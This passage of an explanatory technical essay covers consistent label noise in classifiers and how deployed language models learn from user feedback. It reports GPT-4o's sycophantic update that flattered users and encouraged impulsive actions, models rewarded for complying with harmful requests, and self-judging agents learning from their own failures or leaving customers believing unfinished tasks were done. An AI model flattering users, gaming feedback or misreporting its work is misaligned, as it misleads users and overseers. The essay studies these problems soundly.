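| Refund dispute | Technical (wrong) | 50 | 0 |
| Technical | Technical (right) | 980 | 0.020 |
| Other billing | Billing (right) | 900 | 0.054 |
| Other billing | Technical (wrong) | 50 | 2.944 |
| Technical | Billing (wrong) | 20 | 3.912 |

The refund disputes have the lowest loss in the dataset, so a filter would discard them last. If it removes the other 70 errors, selection precision rises from 94% to 97.4%, but a model trained on the filtered data sends every refund dispute to the wrong queue. The noise transition matrix does not reveal the problem, because its diagonal entries are still 0.90 and 0.98. The theorem that correct labels have lower loss does not apply, because it assumes the same error rate for all tickets of a class.

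On the lockout tickets, one label in ten was right. For refund disputes, the stored data do not contain a single right label.

### Two explanations for the same labels

A better filter would not solve this problem. Two companies could have identical tickets and identical staff labels but different routing rules. Suppose staff at both always send refund disputes to the technical queue, which is correct under the second company's rules but wrong under the first's, which send them to billing. A method that uses only the tickets and the observed labels receives the same input at both companies, so it produces the same model, which misroutes refund disputes at one of them. A method that makes random choices produces each possible model with the same probability at both, so it can't reliably route refund disputes correctly at both either.

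Theorists often prove a learning task impossible by constructing two cases that produce the same data. Diochnos calls this the method of induced distributions and uses it for malicious noise, where an adversary can change the item as well as its label.

The argument also covers errors that people make only sometimes. Suppose staff choose "billing" for 70% of tickets with a certain wording. At least three explanations fit. The first two come from an example in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022), and the third follows from the same arithmetic.

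| Explanation | Tickets that belong to billing | Billing tickets mislabelled | Technical tickets mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are billing tickets, and staff often slip | 100% | 30% | – |
| The wording is ambiguous, and staff are fairly careful | 70% | 10% | 23.3% |
| All are technical tickets, and staff are usually wrong | 0% | – | 70% |

If either of the first two explanations is correct, "billing" is the best answer for this wording, so uncertainty about the error rates doesn't harm the model's predictions, but if the third is correct, the best answer is "technical".

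The observed labels reveal only the total on the left of this equation:

p(ỹ = j | x) = Σ_i T_ij(x) · p(y = i | x).

Many combinations of error rates and true-label probabilities produce the same observed-label probabilities. According to *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2021), this is true even if the same table of error rates, T, applies to every item. Anyone who knows T can work out the true-label probabilities from the observed labels, but estimating both T and those probabilities requires a further assumption.

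### Assumptions that restore identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if different values of it can never produce the same data. Liu, Cheng and Zhang proved that three labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify T(x), the error rates for a particular item, provided that the labels are informative and the errors are independent once the item and its true class are fixed. With two queues, labels are informative if staff choose "billing" at different rates for billing and technical tickets.

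The proof uses Joseph Kruskal's 1970s theorem on inferring a hidden variable from several observations of it. With K classes and p labels per item, the theorem guarantees identifiability if the ranks of the p error tables add up to at least 2K + p − 1. Each informative label contributes a rank of K, so three labels give 3K, which reaches the required 2K + 2 whenever there are at least two classes. Two labels give 2K, one short of the required 2K + 1. Liu and colleagues show separately that with two labels, different error tables can produce the same data.

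Suppose three staff members independently label each ticket that has the wording from the table. Under the first explanation, all three choose "billing" for 0.7³ = 34% of the tickets. Under the second, they do so for 51%, because the labels agree more often when the tickets differ. A company with many such sets of three labels could tell the first two explanations apart. But under the third explanation the figure is again 34%, so the extra labels cannot distinguish staff who are wrong 30% of the time from staff who are wrong 70% of the time.

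The theorem identifies T(x) only up to a permutation of the labels, so "billing" and "technical" can swap places. To choose between the two versions, the company has to assume that its staff are usually right, which is false for refund disputes. Asking two more people who don't know the rule wouldn't help, because they would also choose "technical".

Collecting three labels for every ticket is expensive. Liu and colleagues describe several assumptions under which a method can work with one label per ticket, but none of them would help it detect the labeling errors in the refund disputes.

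| Assumption | What replaces the extra labels | Why refund disputes stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Some items certainly belong to a known class (anchor points) | The observed labels on those items show that class's error rates | The anchor points may be other kinds of ticket, with other error rates |
| Each item shares its true label and error rates with its two nearest neighbours | The neighbours' labels | The neighbours are refund disputes too, with the same wrong label |
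| Items fall into groups with one error table each, and the model describes them by features that are independent within a class | The features, which act as further evidence about the true class | Every label in their group is the same, so the labels are not informative |

The assumption about neighbours often holds in practice. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which more than 99% of items had the same true label as their two nearest neighbours when the features came from a network trained on clean labels, and around 80% did when the network was trained on noisy labels.

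The number of features needed for the last assumption depends on whether the groups are known. If they are, K independent features are enough, which means two for a desk with two queues. If there are G unknown groups, the theorem requires 2GK − 1 features, which means seven for two queues and two unknown groups. Fitting a single table to two groups with different error rates does not avoid this requirement, because the table must be wrong for at least one of them.

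Liu and colleagues also tested how the choice of features affects estimates of the noise transition matrix. On CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, the estimated entries were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points when the features came from a network trained on the noisy labels. With features from networks trained without labels, the average error fell to 2.9 or 2.5 points, depending on the training method.

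Their result suggests that the second network's judgement in co-teaching can be seen as an additional noisy label. They ask whether a third network would help, but warn that networks trained in similar ways become statistically dependent, which violates the theorem's independence assumption.

### Experiments with errors that form a pattern

Gui and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with pairwise label noise at rates of 50% and 60%, to see how losses behave when wrong labels match or outnumber right ones. At 60%, the ideal network would have a loss of 0.916 on right labels and 0.511 on wrong ones, as with the billing tickets in the first step above. At 50%, the two losses would be equal. In the trained networks, wrong labels could have a lower loss than right ones. The same happened with structured noise at these rates.

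Those experiments needed very high error rates, but in *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) produced a similar failure with only 2.7% of the labels wrong. They relabelled every CIFAR-10 aeroplane on the ground as "automobile", which changed about 1,350 labels, or 27% of the aeroplane class. They then trained a standard image network and checked after each epoch which labels matched its predictions. The network fitted the wrong labels early in training, before early stopping could have separated them from the right ones. Under symmetric noise, the same test separated right labels from wrong ones well.

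Bai and colleagues call such errors subclass-dominant noise, meaning that the most common label within some subclass is wrong. The network learned these wrong labels early because many similar samples shared them, which is also why it usually learns correct labels early.

They then built a larger test from CIFAR-100, which divides its images into 20 classes of five subclasses each. In every class, they gave some or all of one subclass the label of the next class. For example, they relabeled whales from "aquatic mammals" to "fish". When 20% of all labels are wrong, the whole subclass is mislabeled, like the refund disputes. At 18%, nine in ten of its labels are wrong, like the lockout tickets. The table shows test accuracy.

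| Method | 12% wrong (60% of the subclass) | 16% wrong (80%) | 18% wrong (90%) | 20% wrong (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.3% | 70.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Mixup alone | 75.8% | 71.7% | 70.3% | 69.4% |
| DivideMix | 79.1% | 72.8% | 70.7% | 70.3% |
| NoiseCluster+ (Bai and colleagues) | 82.2% | 80.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

With clean labels, the same network reached 85.2%. When a whole subclass had the wrong label, standard training reached 68.5%, almost exactly four fifths of that. One would expect this from a network that learned the labels well and therefore misclassified one subclass in five.

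DivideMix, which includes mixup, was 3.2 points better than mixup alone when 60% of the subclass was mislabeled. Its advantage was at most 1.2 points when the errors were more consistent. Bai and colleagues examined the samples DivideMix had classified as clean and found that it had filtered out wrong labels well in only three of the 20 classes.

Subclass errors damaged the network's internal features much less than its predictions. Bai and colleagues froze a network trained with 20% subclass errors, replaced its final layer and trained the new layer on clean labels. Accuracy rose from 68.5% to 81.7%. For a network trained with 20% symmetric noise, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 72.3% to 73.4%. The network trained with subclass errors had apparently learned to recognise whales as a distinct kind of animal but assigned them to the wrong class.

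NoiseCluster uses this structure. It trains a network well past the usual stopping point, groups the samples with the same observed label by their features, and assumes that the largest group is labelled correctly. It then gives each remaining group the label of the class whose samples are closest to it. This step assumes that a mislabelled group looks more like its true class than the class people put it in, which is often true of whales, since they resemble dolphins. Bai and colleagues say the method could perform poorly when the wrongly and correctly labelled samples of a class are very similar. Lockout tickets might be an example, because they read like reports of technical faults.

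Pre-training did not help. Bai and colleagues trained on labels with 18% subclass errors, starting either from scratch or from one of two networks pre-trained on the images without labels. The pre-trained networks learned the right labels sooner, but they also fitted the wrong ones sooner, and the better of the two fitted them soonest. Deployed models are usually pre-trained, so they may pick up a consistent mistake from corrections especially fast.

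Bai and colleagues found some evidence of such groups in a real dataset, Clothing1M, which contains clusters of mislabelled photographs, such as sleep T-shirts that sellers had listed as underwear. NoiseCluster reached 75.5% accuracy on that dataset, compared with 69.2% for standard training and 74.8% for the best earlier method they list. The 0.7-point lead over the earlier method suggests either that such groups cause only a small part of the remaining error or that NoiseCluster misses many of them.

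*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) creates label errors by damaging the items, so the cause of the errors is known. It starts with correctly labelled data, blurs an image or deletes values from a record, then has a pool of classifiers label the damaged version and averages their answers. If the damage thickens the strokes of a handwritten 4 until the top closes, the classifiers may call it a 9. An optional stricter version includes only items that every classifier labelled correctly before the damage.

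Islam and colleagues built 90 settings from CIFAR-10, MNIST and the tabular dataset Adult. In some of them, Co-teaching and DivideMix failed in ways they did not when unreliable labellers caused a similar share of errors. A method's accuracy at 30% noise, for example, therefore depends on where the errors come from. The labellers were classifiers, but in some CIFAR-10 settings their uncertainty was closer to that of human annotators than the uncertainty in an existing artificial benchmark was.

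### When ignoring the noise is optimal

Filters cannot find consistent errors, and a model can often learn the right answers despite inconsistent errors, even without a filter. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss* that, in one sense, a method can hardly do better than to treat every label as correct.

Their argument begins with a measure called relative signal strength, which compares how clearly the observed labels favour one class with how clearly the true labels do. Let η_i(x) be the probability that item x truly belongs to class i, and η̃_i(x) the probability that a person gives it label i. The relative signal strength is

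M(x) = min_j [max_i η̃_i(x) − η̃_j(x)] / [max_i η_i(x) − η_j(x)].

With two classes, the signal simplifies to (η̃ − ½)/(η − ½), where η and η̃ now refer to one of the two classes, or to zero if that ratio is negative. For a ticket that certainly belongs to billing and that 90% of staff label correctly, the signal is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. For a muddled billing ticket that 55% label correctly, it is 0.1. For lockout tickets and refund disputes, it is zero. If there are no ties, the signal is positive exactly when the most common observed label is also the most probable true label.

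Now suppose the signal is above some level κ for all but a share ε of the items. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues consider every labelling problem that fits this description and ask how well a method can do on the worst of them. They measure excess error, the error rate beyond that of the best possible classifier. With K classes and n samples, no method can guarantee an average excess error below

((K − 1)/K) · ε + a term proportional to (1/κ) · √(1/n).

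The first term comes from a construction much like the refund disputes. A single item has probability ε, and people always label it class 1, whichever of the K classes it truly belongs to. The observed labels are therefore the same in every case and can't be used to infer the true class. If the true class is chosen uniformly at random, any method gets the item wrong with probability (K − 1)/K, however much data it has. In the ticket example, refund disputes are 50 of the 2,000 tickets, or 2.5%. With two queues, the guaranteed loss is half of that, or 1.25% of all tickets.

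More data reduces the second term, but slowly when the signal is weak. Lowering the signal from 0.8 to 0.1 makes the term eight times as large, and returning it to its original size takes 64 times as many samples.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues then study a method that ignores the noise and picks, from a fixed set of classifiers, the one that disagrees with the fewest observed labels. If the set includes the best predictor of the observed labels, the average excess error is at most

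ε + a term that grows no faster than (1/κ) · √(V/n), apart from logarithmic factors.

Here V measures how flexible the set of classifiers is. The two bounds nearly match, so no other method can have a much better guarantee without more information. With two classes, however, the first terms differ by a factor of two. A method that could identify the tickets with no signal could guess at random on them and be right half the time, while one that fits the labels as given may get all of them wrong.

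Im and Grigas (2023) reach a similar conclusion for two classes in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. They show that the unavoidable error is proportional to the noise level, and that simply training on the noisy labels achieves the best possible bound with respect to that level.

Ignoring the noise does no harm in the long run if the most common observed label is right for every item. When each item has one certain true class, this means that people must choose that class more often than any single wrong one. The earlier condition required this only for each class as a whole, but here it must hold for every kind of item.

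When the true class is uncertain, the condition is stricter. If a ticket has a 52% chance of belonging to billing, then at the careful staff's error rates the chance that someone labels it "billing" is 0.52 × 0.90 + 0.48 × 0.02 = 48%, so the more common label is "technical". Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues prove that ignoring the noise is safe for every set of true probabilities only if errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes and the right label remains more common than any single wrong one.

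The guarantee depends on the classifiers being too simple to memorise individual mistakes. A large network can fit every label, which makes V/n large and the bound useless. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues acknowledge that large networks trained on all the labels often do much worse than methods designed for noise. They recommend taking features from a model trained without the noisy labels and fitting only a linear classifier to those features.

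Large networks may need less protection than this suggests. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that some large, deep image networks performed best after fitting all their training labels, even with heavy noise, and did not visibly benefit from early stopping. It presents this as an empirical hypothesis. In Gui and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with heavy uniform noise, accuracy under standard training fell almost 30 points from the best epoch to the last, so the result must depend on the network and how it is trained.

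### Human errors are only partly consistent

In practice, the main question is how often the usual human label is wrong. If staff sent 40% of lockout tickets to the technical queue instead of 90%, the signal would be (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2. The ideal network would give right labels a loss of 0.511 and wrong ones 0.916, so filtering by loss would remove mistakes and keep a large network from memorising them.

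The human labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are mostly of this partly consistent kind. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image. One set of labels uses a random worker's label for each image. A harder set, called "Worst", uses a wrong label if any of the three workers made a mistake, which makes 40% of its labels wrong. For CIFAR-100, one worker labelled each image, and 40% of the labels were wrong. The table combines test accuracies from Wei and colleagues and from Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues.

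| Method | CIFAR-10, one worker's labels (17% wrong) | CIFAR-10, Worst (40% wrong) | CIFAR-100 (40% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.0% | 77.7% | 55.5% |
| Co-teaching+ | 89.7% | 83.3% | 57.9% |
| DivideMix | 95.2% | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| ProMix | 97.4% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| Linear classifier that ignores the noise | 98.8% | 95.7% | 83.2% |

Standard training on clean labels reached 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100. Methods that filter or rewrite labels therefore recovered much of the accuracy lost to human errors. Co-teaching+ gained over five points on the Worst labels, but only 2.4 points on CIFAR-100.

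The linear classifier had the highest accuracy in two of the three columns, but this is weak evidence against filtering because it used features from DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues say that the classifier's accuracy depends entirely on the quality of such features. Even with them, it was slightly less accurate than ProMix on Worst, where the errors were most concentrated.

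Wei and colleagues also generated artificial errors that had the same noise transition matrix as the human errors but did not depend on the individual image. On Worst, standard training was 9.0 points less accurate with the human errors than with the artificial ones. The difference was 2.6 points for Co-teaching+ and 0.3 for DivideMix. The pattern in human errors therefore reduced accuracy less for these methods than for standard training. On CIFAR-100 the differences were about a point or less, and accuracy was sometimes higher with the human errors.

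Some of the human errors are also debatable. In CIFAR-100, workers often labelled a picture of a man holding a flatfish as "man", while the official label is "flatfish". Keeping such a label lowers a filter's measured precision but doesn't teach the model anything false.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues estimated how many images have no signal. They trained one linear classifier on the clean labels and another on Worst, using the same features, and compared their predicted probabilities on the test images. From this they conjecture that the usual label is wrong for at most 4% of images, even though 40% of the training labels are wrong. Enough data and a suitable method could in principle recover the right answer for the rest.

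Staff who apply company rules to tickets that a model has already sorted could make many more consistent errors than the workers who labelled these images. The 4% estimate also required clean labels, so a company that has only its staff's labels cannot work out what share of its tickets the usual label gets wrong.

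## What happens when deployed models learn from users

People who use a chatbot rarely label its answers, unlike the workers who labelled the CIFAR images by choosing from a fixed list of classes. They rephrase the request, complain, say thanks or leave, and the developer has to infer from this whether the answer was good. This inference adds a second source of error, because the system can misinterpret a user who was right as well as learn from one who was wrong.

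### Feedback in real conversations

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two collections of chatbot logs. WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS from a site where people compare anonymous models. The researchers read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out and explaining how to fix it, or asking for missing information. Praise was rare, but in the WildChat sample 30 of 34 second messages contained some kind of feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards.

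Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify messages from WildChat's million conversations. They found that 26.5% of all messages retried an earlier request with some feedback and 1.25% were praise, a ratio of about 21 to 1. They counted a heavily reworded request as a new one, which may be why they found less feedback. Most labels at the ticket desk were confirmations, but a chatbot's developer mostly gets complaints or no feedback at all.

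Detecting the feedback automatically is hard. With the better of two prompts, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback messages in the hand-labelled conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

Users also praise some harmful answers. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones in both collections, and in LMSYS they were also the worst written. Many came from users who were trying to talk the model into something harmful and praised it when it complied. Because a group of users gives this misleading praise for the same kind of request, a model trained to repeat praised answers would learn to comply with such requests.

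### Whether the feedback improves a model

To test feedback as training data, Liu and colleagues took answers that users had criticised and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new ones. In one version it saw only the original request, and in the other it also saw the complaint. They then trained two smaller models on 20,000 conversations with the new answers. For comparison, they used KTO, a method that trains a model towards the original answers that users praised and away from those they criticised. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short exercises, and on part of WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder. These are the results for WildChat:

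| Training data | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, with praise and criticism (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers after criticism, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers after criticism, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

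Showing the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench but lowered both scores on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already spell out what they want in WildBench requests, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows such requests less closely. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, since new answers to random requests produced it too.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback was useful and the automatic judges missed it. They took good answers to 500 hard questions and planted an error in each, in four ways. One was to delete a crucial detail, such as the condition that stops a database command from deleting every record. A model then revised the answer, with or without a message explaining the error. They repeated this with 1,000 real complaints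 from chat logs. The table shows how often the revision fixed the problem.

| Problem and model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

(For planted errors with Qwen3-8B, another passage in the paper gives 42.7% and 77.9%.) Vaguer feedback also helped Qwen3-8B, which fixed 59.5% of the planted errors when told only that the answer was wrong. The improvement was about a third of that from a full explanation. A thumbs-down on its own may therefore carry much less information than a correction.

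A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. Among real complaints where only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash had written both, and in 54% when Qwen3-8B had. Judges also did worse on problems they could not solve themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions of planted errors, it chose the right one 87.7% of the time if it had been able to fix the error unaided, and 72.2% if it had needed feedback. A filter that relies on a model's judgement would therefore tend to discard the corrections that the model could learn most from, much as a filter based on the serving model's margin does.

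The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, automatic judges often preferred answers written without the feedback. Liu and colleagues also used an automatic judge to grade their trained models, so the grading may explain part of their negative result. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model, and they left out all praise and about half of the complaints, because those reflected one user's wishes (a request that a pasta recipe be vegan, for example) or gave no advice that would apply to other users.

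Their measure for real complaints is also weak because it counts a problem as fixed if the new answer does what the user asked, so a model that followed a mistaken user would get full credit. The measure agreed closely with human annotators on planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only weakly on real complaints (0.24). Together, the studies are good evidence that complaints contain information a model lacks, but they do not establish how many complaints are right.

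Two training experiments had better results. Jin and colleagues had a language model rewrite its unsatisfactory answers using the user's next message, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. Without a quality filter, the model gained 2.5 points in a test on WildChat users and 3.3 on standard benchmarks. When reward models removed low-quality examples, including rewrites that scored below the original answer, the gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points. Much of the improvement did not come from the users' feedback. In the WildChat test, the untrained model beat ChatGPT's original answers 32.5% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a model trained on rewrites made without feedback and 52.0% for one trained on rewrites made with it. If automatic judges often miss genuine fixes, the filter probably discarded some useful feedback.

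*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a training method that needs no separate judge. It compares the probability the model gives each word of its answer before and after the model reads the user's next message. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of each extra word from 0.5 to 0.05, each of those words gets a training signal of ln(0.05/0.5) = −2.3, so training makes it less likely. An irrelevant reply hardly changes the probabilities, so it has little effect on training.

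After training on 14,000 real conversations from a curated part of WildChat, Qwen3-8B gained 0.8 to 2.6 points on all five benchmark scores. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on one benchmark but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The method depends on how the model reacts to a complaint, so training will reinforce users' mistakes if the model tends to give in to users who are wrong.

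### Small models that train every night

All these experiments used fixed logs. In a deployed system, each update changes the answers that users react to next, so mistakes can build up. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this in 127 runs of up to a year. A small language model, usually Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, worked on 30 tasks a day. A judge chose the attempts that looked successful, and overnight the model trained on them and on other recently chosen attempts from a replay buffer. The users were simulated, so Kongsilp could record the true outcome of every attempt.

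The model learned mainly from its own accepted attempts, so the main danger was that failed attempts would be accepted. Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the task is to buy a product that matches a request. Kongsilp counted attempts scoring below 0.5 out of 1 as failures. Each run also included regular exams on 50 separate tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

The first experiment compared four judges, with five runs of 14 days each. (One self-judging run crashed.)

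| Judge | How it decided | Average score, day 7 | Average score, day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Used the benchmark's own score | 62 | 63 |
| Stated verdict | Read the simulated user's intended reaction without error | – | 42 |
| Self | The model reviewed its own attempt | 55 | 27 |
| Self, with the user's words | The model also saw what the user said | 45 | 23 |
| No learning | – | – | 14 |

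Learning from the model's own judgments worked almost as well as learning from true outcomes for a week, then lost most of the gain. Longer runs did not restore it. In five year-long runs where the model also saw the user's words, the average score rose from 15 to a peak of 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. In the one year-long run judged by true outcomes, the score stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 onward. Changing the design of the trainable part of the model did not prevent the decline.

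One likely cause is the confirmation bias described earlier for rewritten labels. Failures made up 17% to 47% of the attempts that self-judging runs learned from, but among these runs the share of failures was only weakly related to the final score. The comparison with the true outcome isn't fully controlled, because the other judges' runs could also retry failed tasks and learn from the retries.

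### Polite thanks for failed attempts

Kongsilp's fifth judge was a separate model that read the user's request and reaction but not the attempt. It was frozen, so the nightly training could not change how it judged. With a simulated user who reacted plainly to the outcome, the first version of this judge accepted at most seven lessons per run in two weeks, but the average score reached 40, compared with 16 for self-judging with the user's words.

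Kongsilp then made the simulated shoppers more realistic. For example, when the model bought nothing, half of them gave up, often politely. With the second version of the reader, two of the five runs reached 55 and 57, close to the 62 reached with true outcomes. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In one case, a shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper left, saying "thank you so much for trying to help me". The reader gave this the top score, with a confidence of 0.92, so the model trained on this failed attempt.

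A rough calculation suggests why this happened so quickly. Before training, the model bought something on only 19% of exam tasks. At that rate, about 24 of the first day's 30 attempts would end without a purchase, and about 12 of those shoppers would give up. In a later test, the second reader mistook 16% of give-ups and polite complaints for successes. At that error rate, it would accept about two failures on the first night. The three ruined runs had each accepted one to three. These runs learned from very few attempts at first, so one failure could make up most of a night's training.

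Ruined runs are also hard to rescue, because the more often a model fails, the larger the share of confirmations that follow failed attempts. In the three ruined runs, at least 96% of the examples the model learned from were failed attempts. The earlier ticket example showed the opposite pattern for corrections, a larger share of which are wrong as the model improves.

The reader made these errors with many users because shoppers with different requests reacted to failure in the same polite way. Politeness is difficult to interpret correctly even for a larger model. When the 32-billion-parameter model that Kongsilp used to train the reader interpreted politely unhappy messages it had written itself, it mistook about half of them for approval.

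The third version of the reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and ignored the reaction if not. On recorded reactions, it mistook only 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, but it recognised fewer plain acceptances (59%, down from 70% for the second version). This was not an independent test, because Kongsilp built the third version after seeing the second one fail and included an almost identical polite give-up in its instructions.

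Four of the five runs with the third reader scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, compared with about 63 for the runs judged by true outcomes. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The other four then fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, although only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures. They learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the runs judged by true outcomes.

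Kongsilp does not know why the gains faded. The small number of lessons may not be the only cause, since the runs with the first reader had even fewer and mostly kept their gains for two weeks. Repetition might be part of the reason. The replay buffer held 40 to 50 lessons, so at two a day each lesson stayed in nightly training for about three weeks, compared with about two days at 20 a day. A run that used true outcomes but only two lessons a day would show whether the small number of lessons caused the fading, but Kongsilp has not yet done one.

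### When users cannot see the outcome

The WebShop users knew whether the purchase was right. In another experiment, on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, the model changed airline bookings and shop orders in a database the customer could not see. A customer might ask the model to cancel all their upcoming flights, get a friendly reply and say thanks, even though the model had not completed the task.

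The third reader was generally correct that these customers were sincerely satisfied, but the customers were often wrong. 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks that a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed fell from 23% to 4%, averaged over three runs. On airline tasks, it fell from 25% to 2%. The 0.6-billion-parameter model fell less, from 21% to 15%, probably because it learned from fewer conversations.

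Many users also share this error, since none of them can see the database. If they react the same way to a completed task and one that only looks complete, the true outcome can't be identified from their reactions, as with the refund disputes.

Correct lessons also lowered performance on some tasks. When the larger model learned only from true successes, its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its overall score fell from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks. Its score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, dropped from 32% to 10%. On this benchmark, Kongsilp did no runs without training, and the exams were small, so the exact size of these changes is uncertain.

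One way to avoid this damage is to leave the model's weights unchanged and save what it learns as text. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested a memory system made by their own company on 97 banking tasks. After each task, the agent wrote down a short rule that it could look up later. Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as an agent with no memory when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when it was also given the right sequence of actions after a failure. All the feedback came from the benchmark's records and was correct by design, so the test does not show how well the memory would work when users are mistaken.

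### How far accepted failures predict the result

Kongsilp compared the 97 WebShop runs that learned from at least one attempt within 14 days. Runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14, with a Spearman's rank correlation of −0.81. Excluding the runs judged by true outcomes weakened the correlation to −0.61.

The correlation is partly circular. Accepting failures can ruin a model, but a ruined model produces mostly failures, so the share rises after the collapse as well as before it. The first night gives cleaner evidence because all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used one of the readers, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it never learned from anything.

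These results may not carry over to real products. Kongsilp designed the WebShop shoppers, including how often they gave up, and a language model played the τ²-bench customers. Larger models might judge themselves better. In WebShop, the model mostly learned to finish a purchase. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it bought something on 99% of exam tasks, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. A few bad examples may undo such a simple habit more easily than they would damage a broader skill.

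### BlenderBot 3 and hostile users

Some companies have trained models on real users' feedback. In August 2022, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that it planned to improve using public conversations. Meta (2022) said it collected feedback when a response was unsatisfactory and had developed algorithms to separate helpful responses from harmful examples. Its stated aim was to learn from helpful teachers and not from people who try to trick the model. Fortune (2022) reported that within days the chatbot had given offensive replies and Meta had collected 70,000 conversations.

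According to SiliconANGLE (2022), the system removed suspect feedback or gave it less weight, based on how the user behaved over the whole conversation. Most of the filters described so far assess one label at a time, but this one assesses the user who gave it. This approach suits trolls, whose errors are deliberate and concentrated in a small group. If someone spends ten messages trying to provoke insults, their approval of the eleventh reply is poor evidence that the reply was good. The filter would probably accept feedback from Kongsilp's polite shoppers, because nothing in their behaviour is hostile.

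In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Weston describes BlenderBot 3x, a later version that Meta trained on six million interactions from BlenderBot 3's users. According to ParlAI's page of the same title, the training used a corrected version of the feedback to encourage responses with positive feedback and discourage low-quality and unsafe ones. BlenderBot 3x conversed better than its predecessor and gave safer responses in challenging situations, according to the same page. Evidently, filtering hostile feedback can leave enough good data to improve a chatbot.

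### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, but it did not measure how much of the problem came from the ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

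A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up because they like it accurately reports their preference, but the rating is wrong as a label of answer quality. If many users share that preference, collecting more ratings makes the flattering answer more likely to score higher. Suppose 70% of users approve of an honest answer and 75% approve of a flattering one. With 100 ratings of each, the difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so the honest answer would score higher about a fifth of the time. With 10,000 ratings of each, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points, and the flattering answer would almost always score higher.

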